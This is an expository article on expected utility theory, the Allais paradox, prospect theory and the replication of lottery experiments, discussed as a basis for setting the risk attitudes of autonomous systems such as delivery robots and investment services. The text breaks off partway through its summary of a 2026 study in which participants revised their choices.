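# Stated and revealed risk preferences as a guide to the policies of autonomous systems

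## Expected utility, risk preferences and the policies of autonomous systems

A risk preference is a person's attitude towards options with uncertain outcomes, that is, how much average gain she would give up for a safer result or for a chance at a better one. Economists and psychologists study risk preferences by asking people what they want and by watching what they choose. Their findings are now useful to engineers, because self-driving cars, automated investment services and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking or buying for a user) take risks on other people's behalf. A car that waits for a larger gap in traffic gives up time for safety, while an investment service that moves a client's savings from bonds into shares gives up security for a higher average return. Somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and an obvious basis for that decision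 is the preferences of the people the system serves.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to whatever ends one has) and lists risk aversion among the four main challenges to it. Economists have also used the theory to predict what people do. If most people break its rules, it fails as a prediction but might still be good advice.

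### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a drive to the airport if someone can put numbers on the chance of a jam. A utility is a number for an outcome, higher for outcomes that the person prefers. If a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

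EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and the theory's one instruction is to choose an option for which this sum is highest. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. Say the boat is seaworthy with probability 50%, and the year has utility 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't. The expected utility is 110, which beats a safe 100 for staying at home.

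Where would anyone get the 200, the 20 and the 100? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences alone, and proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries obey four axioms has a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms, in words:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
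- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two she prefers.

Independence in symbols, where ≽ stands for "is at least as good as" and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise: for all lotteries A, B and C, and every p between 0 and 1,

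A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defends continuity in a case where it looks doubtful, when one of the outcomes is death. Its example is that people cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, and so accept a very small chance of dying to gain $10.

The theorem relies most heavily on the independence axiom, which has also drawn the most criticism. The economist Mark Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, sets out the usual argument for it with a coin toss. Before the toss, you pick A or B. You get your pick if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. Your pick matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you face a plain choice between A and B, so you should pick as you would have without the coin. People still violate the axiom, most famously in a set of choices that the French economist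 Maurice Allais devised.

The theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the unit of a utility scale, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. So one user's 10 and another user's 8 aren't comparable without further assumptions, and a system that serves both users can't simply add the two numbers.

### Risk aversion and the two readings of utility

Suppose someone can choose between £100 for sure and a 50% chance of £300, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth £150 on average, so taking the £100 is a textbook case of risk aversion. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* uses this case to show how expected utility theory accounts for risk aversion by letting utility rise more slowly than money. If a person's utility is the square root of the sum in pounds, the sure £100 has utility 10 and the gamble has expected utility 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7,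 so she takes the £100. She would take any sure sum above £75, which has the same utility as the gamble. Economists call this sum the gamble's certainty equivalent.

The utilities 10 and 8.7 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, they are not amounts of anything. Utility is a compact way of writing down consistent preferences, and the square root describes this person's caution without explaining it. On the second, utility measures something real, such as how good an outcome is or how far it advances her goals. The square root then implies that the first £100 is worth more to her than the next £200. This kind of claim is plausible for money but much less so for some other goods, which is where the choice of reading starts to matter.

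Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At the first accident, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. If all lives are equally valuable, sending the team to the second accident has the higher expected value, equivalent to 1.5 lives saved rather than 1. Thoma thinks that many people, after deliberating, would send the team to the first accident, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She then lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The expected number saved at the second accident is now 1.02, so a centre that maximises expected value must still send the team there.

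Someone who prefers the certain rescue here shows pure risk aversion: risk aversion about value itself, beyond what the falling value of extra units explains. Only the second reading of utility rules it out. On the first reading the utility function may bend in lives saved as freely as in pounds, because it never claimed to measure what lives are worth. (Thoma's view of what people would do is her own judgement about an invented case; she ran no experiment.)

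Thoma's decision theory chapter reports a calculation by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler that gives a separate reason to doubt that the falling value of each extra dollar explains all ordinary caution. If a person maximises expected utility, values each extra dollar a little less than the last, and always refuses an even bet to lose $10 or win $11, that person must also refuse every even bet with a possible loss of $100, however large the prize. Hardly anyone would refuse all such bets. If a designer fitted a utility curve to a client's choices about small sums, and an investment service then applied it to her pension, the service would behave absurdly even though the data were sensible.

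### Where a risk attitude enters a system policy

A system policy is the rule by which an autonomous system picks an action in each situation. Designers usually set this rule indirectly, by writing an objective function that gives outcomes a score and then programming or training the system to maximise the average score. A self-driving car's score might be a weighted combination of travel time, fuel use and accidents. Thoma points out, as people in the field seldom do, that if the score measures how well the system meets its goals, a system that maximises the average score is risk neutral about meeting them. A designer who chooses this objective therefore also chooses the system's attitude to risk, even if she doesn't consider it.

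In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be satisfied with a car that, on average, does not crash. They also reject the opposite extreme, because a car that judged every plan by its worst possible outcome would never leave the garage. The options between these extremes are easiest to see in a small example.

A delivery robot has two routes. The back streets take 30 minutes for sure. The main road takes 20 minutes with probability 90% and 100 minutes with probability 10%, when the bridge is up. A risk-neutral policy compares the averages and takes the main road, which is two minutes quicker. A risk-averse policy gives up the two minutes to be rid of the bridge. The designer can build that caution in at several points:

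| What the designer has the robot compare | Back streets | Main road | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 30 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 | Main road |
| Average of the squared minutes | 900 | 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,360 | Back streets |
| Chance of taking over an hour (limit: 5%) | 0% | 10% | Back streets |
| Average of the worst 20% of trips | 30 | (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60 | Back streets |

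Squaring the minutes changes the objective function itself. Whether the result is pure risk aversion depends on what the squares represent. If a dinner that arrives after 100 minutes really is 25 times as bad as one that arrives after 20, the squares measure the harm, and the robot is risk neutral about harm. If instead every minute of waiting is equally bad for the customer, the squares add caution for its own sake. The robot takes the back streets either way, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which the designer had in mind.

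Majumdar and Pavone are wary of this sort of reshaping, and of popular formulas that penalise spread. In one of their examples, a robot scores each option by its average cost plus its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and picks the option with the lower score. Depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, the first option costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first option is better under the first disturbance and equal under the others, but the robot picks the second because it scores 3.4375 and the first scores 3.75.

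A limit on the probability of harm rules out some ways of pursuing an objective without changing the objective itself. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this as now the prevailing approach to safety in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. The system maximises its average reward while keeping the average of some measure of harm, such as the frequency of accidents, below a threshold. The best policy under such a limit can be random. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose its route, it will be over an hour late on exactly 5% of trips and will average 29 minutes, a minute better than always using the back streets.

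A limit on late deliveries also implies a penalty for each one. If every delivery that takes over an hour adds a penalty of 20 minutes, the main road's average comes to 28 + 0.1 × 20 = 30 minutes, the same as the back streets. Many of the training methods that Kushwaha and colleagues survey find this penalty by raising it while the system breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. A designer who sets a limit of 5% is therefore still trading minutes against late deliveries, but doesn't have to look at the size of the penalty.

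A probability limit ignores how bad the bad outcome is. The robot's 5% rule would treat delays of 100 minutes and 100 hours alike. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example. One option has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%; the other has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Suppose a robot compares the options only by the lowest level of loss that each will exceed at most 30% of the time. That level is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the second, despite its 20% chance of a loss of ten billion.

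They prefer a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk, the last row of the table, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes. This measure does change when a bad outcome gets worse. The designer still has to choose the share, but the choice hardly matters in this example, because the main road scores better only if the share exceeds 80% of trips. The measure can also be inconsistent over a sequence of decisions. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a plan looks too risky at the outset but acceptable in every situation that could arise one step later.

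### Three kinds of stated preference, and revealed preference

The calculations so far use an hour, 5% and the worst fifth of trips as their most important inputs without justifying them. To get these values from customers, the designer can ask them or observe them. There are three ways of asking, which researchers often group together as "stated preference".

In a hypothetical choice, the customer says which of the two routes she would want, but her answer has no consequences. The designer can describe situations that would be unethical to stage, such as a choice between two kinds of crash, and can fix the probabilities exactly. The answers can also yield a whole utility curve. Machina describes a method in which a decision analyst asks the client what sure sum she finds exactly as good as a 50% chance of some large amount, then repeats the question with that sum in place of the large amount,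 and so on. Starting from £300, the person above with the square-root utility function would answer £75 and then £18.75. The method assumes that the client obeys the independence axiom. If she doesn't, the curve will depend on which questions the analyst asks.

A self-rating is a person's answer to a question such as "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" It takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to think about probabilities, so it suits a designer who wants to sort users among a few preset settings. But no formula converts a rating of 7 into a limit for the robot, such as a number of minutes or a probability.

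A customer can also state a risk preference in a written instruction, such as "Be quick, but never leave me waiting more than an hour." Users of AI agents already give instructions this way, and developers do something similar on a larger scale. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. An instruction can include priorities and exceptions that a rating scale cannot, and this one roughly translates into a limit on the probability of a wait longer than an hour. Taken literally, however, "never" sets that limit at zero and always rules out the main road, and the customer may well have meant something less strict.

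A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices with real consequences for the chooser, such as paying extra for a guaranteed delivery slot. It appeals to designers because the customer has spent her own money or time on the choice. Many economists take preferences to be just patterns of choice, whereas most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On the philosophers' view, a choice can be a misleading guide to the preference behind it. A customer who pays for the guaranteed slot may hate late dinners, dislike uncertainty as such, or believe that the bridge is up far more often than it is. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people actually choose, suggests a fourth possibility, that she knows the true probability but gives it too much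 weight. A robot that copied her choice would do the same thing in all four cases but would serve her well in only some of them.

Suppose that a customer rates her risk tolerance a 7, picks the back streets in a questionnaire, writes "be quick", and then keeps paying for the service that uses the main road. If she has a single risk preference and each method measures it with some error, the designer has a statistical problem, and better measurement will help. But if her preference depends on the method used to measure it, she may have no single preference for the robot to copy.

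Even a clean measurement of people's risk preferences would not settle whether a system should copy them. The section on *Prospect Theory* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* says that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, but that this does not make it the best theory for an artificial agent to act on. Yet the same section advises anyone building an advice-giving system to find out what risks its users are prepared to take. Whether stated preferences can guide system policies therefore depends on whether people have a stable risk preference and, if they do, whether a system should copy it.

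## Lottery experiments: how choices depart from expected utility

The cleanest test of expected utility theory uses lotteries whose prizes and probabilities the chooser knows, so a mistaken belief about the odds cannot explain a strange choice. A single choice rarely counts against the theory, because some utility function will fit almost any choice. Experimenters therefore ask for two or more choices and look for combinations that no utility function fits.

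### Allais's choices

Allais published the best-known combination in 1953, as a thought experiment. You choose between A and B and then, as a separate matter, between C and D:

| Option | 500 million francs | 100 million francs | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The usual answers are A and D, and each is easy to defend by itself. A removes a 1% chance of missing out on a fortune. D gives up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large. But if u is a utility function and the sums are in millions, a person who prefers A to B and D to C must satisfy both of these lines:

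A over B: u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0), so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

D over C: 0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

The lines contradict each other no matter how much the person likes money or how cautious she is, because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of u.

These choices violate the independence axiom. A and B both contain an 89% chance of 100 million francs. Replacing it in both with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under the axiom, this shouldn't change anyone's preference, and economists call the change that occurs anyway the common consequence effect. Machina's intuition is that the better off you would have been if things had gone the other way, the less risk you want to bear now. Someone who has just missed an 89% chance of 100 million francs wants to be sure of getting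 something, whereas someone who would probably have received nothing anyway is more willing to gamble.

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed the answers from 81 experiments of this kind. In one of them, which John Conlisk ran in 1989 with Allais's probabilities and imaginary prizes of up to $5 million, 43.6% of the 236 participants chose A and D. Only 6.8% chose B and C, which breaks the axiom in the opposite direction. The remaining participants, about half, gave answers that expected utility theory allows. So the "usual" answers weren't a majority even here. The evidence against the theory is that most violations went in the same direction. If the violators had been choosing at random, about as many would have chosen B and C as A and D.

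Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among professional investors. They gave 156 money managers at a workshop similar choices, with prizes of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index instead of on stated probabilities, and 53% chose the combination that violates the axiom.

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the great defenders of expected utility theory, violated it when he first saw Allais's problem, but on reflection decided that he had been wrong. Machina cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, that gave other people the same chance to reconsider. Participants answered problems like Allais's and then read written arguments for and against the expected utility position. None of the three experiments found a predominant net swing towards the answers that the theory allows. A designer who wants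 to correct such choices before a system copies them therefore can't assume that customers would welcome the correction.

### The common ratio effect, reflection and framing

Allais's article contained another problem of this sort. The most famous version of that problem comes from the 1979 article in which Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory. They asked 95 people to imagine a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure 3,000. The same people then chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred the chance of 4,000.

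The new probabilities are the old ones divided by four. If we set u(0) to zero, choosing the sure sum implies that u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), so an expected utility maximiser who takes the sure sum must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. The tendency to switch to the 20% chance of 4,000 is called the common ratio effect. Going from certainty to 80% evidently feels like a bigger loss than going from 25% to 20%, though both cut the probability of winning by a fifth.

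Kahneman and Tversky also turned the prizes into losses. Now 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average. People had favored the certain option when the same amounts were gains. Psychologists call this reversal the reflection effect.

Whether an outcome looks like a gain or a loss can depend on the wording alone. One group of 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 pounds, then chose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing; 84% took the sure 500. A second group of 68 imagined that they had received 2,000 pounds, then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing; 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up 1,500 pounds richer for sure and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. An automated investment service that asks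 its clients hypothetical questions has to word them as gains or as losses, and the wording may determine which portfolio the clients appear to want.

### Prospect theory in numbers

Prospect theory accounts for these results by replacing both ingredients of expected utility. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of total wealth. And they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of by the probability. Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory in 1992, under the name of cumulative prospect theory, and estimated its parameters. With the median estimates, the value of a gain or loss x is

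v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar matter a little less, in both directions. The 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, which makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and γ = 0.69 for losses

If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p. At γ = 0.61, the function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance gets about 79%. The function is steep near 0 and 1 and rather flat in between.

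These values are enough to work through the common ratio problem:

| Option | Weight | Value of the prize | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The sure 3,000 beats the 80% chance of 4,000, and the 20% chance of 4,000 beats the 25% chance of 3,000, matching what most of the 95 people chose. On this value function, 4,000 is worth only 29% more than 3,000, which is too little to offset the drop in weight from 1 to 0.607 but more than enough to offset the drop from 0.291 to 0.261.

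The word "cumulative" refers to how the theory treats lotteries with several prizes. The 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, so making a lottery worse could make it look better. For example, a 20% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.261. Replacing it with a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99 makes the lottery slightly worse, but if each 10% gets its own weight of 0.186, the total weight rises to 0.372 and the lottery looks much better. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people spot and discard such options before they start weighing. The 1992 version instead ranks the prizes from best to worst. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). The $100 then gets 0.186 and the $99 gets 0.261 − 0.186 = 0.075, which add up to 0.261 again. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst.

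All these parameters come from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three sessions, several days apart, a computer showed each student 56 two-outcome lotteries, each involving only gains or only losses. Beside each lottery was a list of seven sure amounts, and the student said whether she preferred each amount to the lottery. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down her certainty equivalent. Each student received $25 regardless of her answers, so the choices were hypothetical.

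The median answers for lotteries with a single outcome of $100 look like this:

| Lottery | Average | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk seeking |

Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. The weighting function accounts for most of the pattern. Overweighting a 5% chance makes an unlikely gain more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening, which would explain why the same household buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Underweighting a 95% chance has the opposite effects. A person with this pattern is cautious in some gambles and bold in others, so a system that inferred general caution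 from her choices about likely gains would mispredict her choices about likely losses.

The pattern gives little information about very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The chance of a serious crash on a single car journey is far below 5%, so a designer who applied the weighting function to it would be extrapolating well outside the data.

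The most telling evidence for loss aversion is a pair of problems that differ by only $70. In one, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The median student wanted the larger amount to be $112, so $30 more of possible loss required $62 more of possible gain. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed outcome, which removed any chance of a loss. The lower outcome again fell by $30, from $50 to $20, but now the median student asked for only $29 more in the higher prize. A smooth utility function over total wealth can't plausibly explain why adding $70 made such a difference, but a reference point at zero readily does.

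The figure of 2.25 deserves less trust than the finding of loss aversion itself. When the students were asked what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202. The theory predicts about $274 when all its parameters are set to their medians. Some mismatch is unsurprising when four medians represent 25 people, but a designer who copied 2.25 into an objective function would build in more caution than the median student showed in that problem.

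The size of the stakes is a further difficulty for prospect theory. The lotteries in the 1992 experiment went up to $400. Applying the same parameters to Allais's original choices, with the value of 100 million francs set at 1, makes 500 million worth 5^0.88, or 4.12. Option B then scores 0.186 × 4.12 + 0.725 × 1 = 1.49, so the theory predicts that people will choose B over option A, a sure 100 million. It would predict A only if the exponent were below about 0.24. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of the problem used a sure prize of 2,400 pounds and a top prize of 2,500, and there the same parameters correctly predict the usual switch. Prospect theory can fit both versions only with different parameters. Rabin and Thaler's warning about fitting a utility curve to small bets also applies to this value function.

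### How well the effects hold up

The 1979 experiments used small groups of students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes and prices. In the pooled data, the answers to 16 of the 17 problems matched the original pattern. The effects depend on comparisons between two problems, such as the sure 3,000 and its scaled-down counterpart, and 12 of the 13 comparisons showed the original effect.

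The common ratio effect, the common consequence effect and the framing effect appeared in all 19 countries. Reflection also appeared in every country when people chose between a sure amount and an 80% chance of a larger one, but in only 16% of countries when they chose between a 25% and a 20% chance. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that people had no clear preference in that second case, so there was no preference to reverse. They split 51 to 49 in the gain version, whereas 65% of the 1979 group had chosen the 20% chance of 4,000. The effects were also generally weaker, with 77% of the results for individual problems in individual countries smaller than the originals.

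Across the 13 comparisons, prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers and expected utility theory for about 44%. A problem like Allais's has four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility theory allows two of them, and prospect theory, with suitable parameters, allows those two and the usual violation. Random answers would therefore fit prospect theory 75% of the time, which makes the 91% less impressive. The result for expected utility theory is stronger evidence, because it fit less often than the 50% expected from random answers.

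A replication of the original problems can show that they weren't flukes, but it can't show what happens with other prizes and probabilities. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, approached this by collecting data on 143 versions of the common ratio problem, with 14,909 pairs of answers, and set the results beside their earlier count for Allais's problem:

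| Effect | Versions tested | Usual direction | No clear effect | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 38 (46.9%) | 27 (33.3%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59.4%) | 43 (30.1%) | 15 (10.5%) |

Few of the opposite results appear to be accidents. In Allais's problem, changing option A into option B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that experimenters who divide this probability equally between the top prize and nothing tend to get the reverse effect, with more people choosing B and C than A and D. One explanation is that in Allais's problem, D's 10% chance of winning seems about as good as C's 11%, so people choose the larger prize. With an equal division, the probabilities are no longer similar, and D is less attractive.

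Several other details matter. Both effects are more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, as with 2,400 and 2,500 pounds. They are also more common when the experimenter states plain probabilities. Presenting a lottery in stages, or as so many tickets out of a hundred, makes them rarer, and for the common ratio effect Blavatskyy and colleagues put the difference at about 21 percentage points. Dividing the probabilities by a larger number strengthens that effect too. If the experimenter divides them by 100, as Allais did, instead of by 4, the share of people who switch in the usual direction rises by about 13 points. (Part of this may be error, since the scaled-down options are so close in expected utility that people can easily pick the wrong one.)

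Whether the money is real may also affect people's choices when the prizes are large. Tversky and Kahneman defended paying a flat fee by saying that real payment had made little difference in experiments like theirs. They cited a study by the economist Colin Camerer in which several hundred people gave essentially the same answers whether or not they played the gamble for real. The data that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected are consistent with this for small sums but not for large ones. People show the common ratio effect more often as imaginary prizes grow, but as real prizes grow they show it less often and more of them make choices that expected utility theory allows. The trend for real prizes is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among experiments in the same country. Real prizes are also "large" only by a modest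 standard, since half of the real-money answers came from experiments with a top prize below $34.

Payment alone can't explain how often people violate the axiom, though. The economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gave students Allais's problem with low prizes in a laboratory. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that only 4 of the 79 students who faced imaginary prizes violated the axiom in either direction, as did 6 of the 74 who faced real ones. In that experiment, the size of the prize evidently mattered more than whether it was real.

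The proportions in the table are therefore hard to interpret. They depend on which versions researchers happened to run, and would have been different if researchers had favoured other numbers. Blavatskyy and colleagues reserve judgement on whether 59.4% is strong evidence against expected utility theory. The case against the theory as a description of behaviour doesn't depend on a particular percentage, since a systematic reversal in either direction violates the independence axiom. But applying a fixed correction for "the Allais effect" to everything a customer says would add error wherever the effect is absent or reversed. A designer has better grounds for expecting that framing will matter, and that people will pay extra for certainty when the alternative is a large hypothetical prize with a small chance of nothing.

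### Differences between people

People varied a good deal in ways that medians and majorities don't show. In the 1992 experiment, one of the 25 students reversed the usual pattern for small probabilities. This student was risk seeking in only 16% of choices about unlikely gains, compared with 78% overall, and in 80% of choices about unlikely losses, compared with 20% overall. Individual students weren't very consistent over time either. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of the lotteries in a later session, the correlation between a student's earlier and later certainty equivalents averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean that the students kept exactly the same order from the most cautious to the boldest.

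They then checked whether people who were cautious about one type of lottery were cautious about the others. Between lotteries of the same type, such as two likely gains, the correlations averaged 0.41. Between likely gains and unlikely losses, the average was only 0.05. It was −0.18 between likely gains and likely losses, and −0.23 between unlikely gains and unlikely losses. Students who were more risk averse about gains therefore tended, if anything, to be slightly more risk seeking about equally probable losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that their data showed no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. That conclusion is tentative, because the study had only 25 students and their answers were noisy. If it's right, a single risk setting can't describe how a customer wants a service to treat both her likely gains and her unlikely losses.

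A designer also can't easily predict a customer's pattern of choices from demographics. Ruggeri and colleagues found no demographic variable that consistently predicted people's answers, and even gender made a reliable difference in fewer than half of the problems. Across 13 comparisons, people most commonly gave five pairs of answers that prospect theory allows and expected utility theory doesn't. Millroth and colleagues had earlier looked for nine such anomalies in a sample where most participants were poor with numbers. Participants most commonly showed two, and nobody showed all nine. A system that applied the full theory to every user would therefore attribute to most of them several biases they don't have.

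The newest data come from an experiment with real bonuses in which Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested 267 American adults between February and April 2026. Their design, which they took from McGranaghan and colleagues, covers both of Allais's effects with three questions. Let M be a moderate prize and H a higher one, and let p and r be probabilities:

- M for sure, or H with probability p
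- M for sure, or H with probability p × r and M with probability 1 − r
- M with probability r, or H with probability p × r

Under expected utility theory, a person must choose the safer option in all three questions or the riskier option in all three. A switch between the top and bottom questions is a common ratio effect, and a switch between the middle and bottom questions is a common consequence effect. (Allais's problem is the case where r is 11% and p is 10/11.) People who switched more often, and whose preferences a utility function therefore captures less well, were harder to predict in a later set of lotteries. An AI model predicted them less accurately from their earlier choices, and less accurately still from instructions they had written for it.

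## Experiments on why the departures occur

Suppose a client of an automated investment service gives answers that no utility function fits. If she would stand by them after thinking them over, they express a taste, and the service has a reason to copy it. If she misread a question or gave up halfway through, copying her answers would repeat her mistake with her savings. The answers look the same in both cases, so experimenters have needed other ways to separate tastes from mistakes. The oldest method is to show people their answers and ask whether they want to change them.

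### Letting people revise their choices

Savage came to accept the independence axiom on reflection, but early experiments found no overall shift towards it among other people who read the arguments. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument for whichever answers they had not chosen. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards, though the group was small and the money was imaginary.

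Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, replaced the experimenter's argument with a principle that the participant had already accepted. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three steps:

1. The participant saw a general rule as a diagram, with coloured circles in place of unknown lotteries. She decided whether to let the rule choose for her or to choose for herself. Six of the rules were axioms, including independence and transitivity.
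2. She made 33 choices among actual lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the questions from earlier studies in which people had often broken these axioms.
3. If her choices broke a rule that she had selected, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay. Some people will agree to anything that looks like a rule, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each axiom. Reversed transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

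For independence the figure was 83%, but wanting to follow the axiom didn't help people do so. Three quarters of those who selected it went on to violate it. This is how they and the participants in a later online experiment dealt with the conflicts (a few cases ended some other way):

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
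| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The top row supports Savage, since people who resolved a conflict usually did so in the axiom's favour. The evidence on independence is much weaker. The 500 online participants brought their choices into line with independence no more often than with its nonsensical reverse, so much of that 31% may reflect a habit of following any rule they had ticked. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online group puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts over independence and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If people revised their choices because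 they understood the axiom's point, one would expect the better reasoners to favour it more.

Not every unresolved conflict is a considered rejection, either. The most popular axiom, which 90% of the laboratory group selected, requires choosing the lottery that gives a better chance of beating any given sum. Participants left 49% of their violations of it in place, though hardly anyone can have a considered preference for the worse lottery. They may have been tired, or may not have seen why their choices broke the rule.

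Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design made the axioms look more appealing than they are. Almost any rule looks sensible next to its nonsensical reverse, and a bare list of prizes and probabilities makes it hard to see that someone might break an axiom to avoid regret. In a laboratory in Bonn, they dropped the reversed rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They also showed what both lotteries would pay for each possible draw, so participants could see when they would regret their choice. Everyone could revise, including people who had never selected the axiom.

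The main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, for a total of 948 cases. The participant never broke the axiom in 59% of cases. In another 25%, the participant broke it and then clearly either rejected the axiom and kept their choices (about 70% of these clear cases) or corrected themselves (about 30%).

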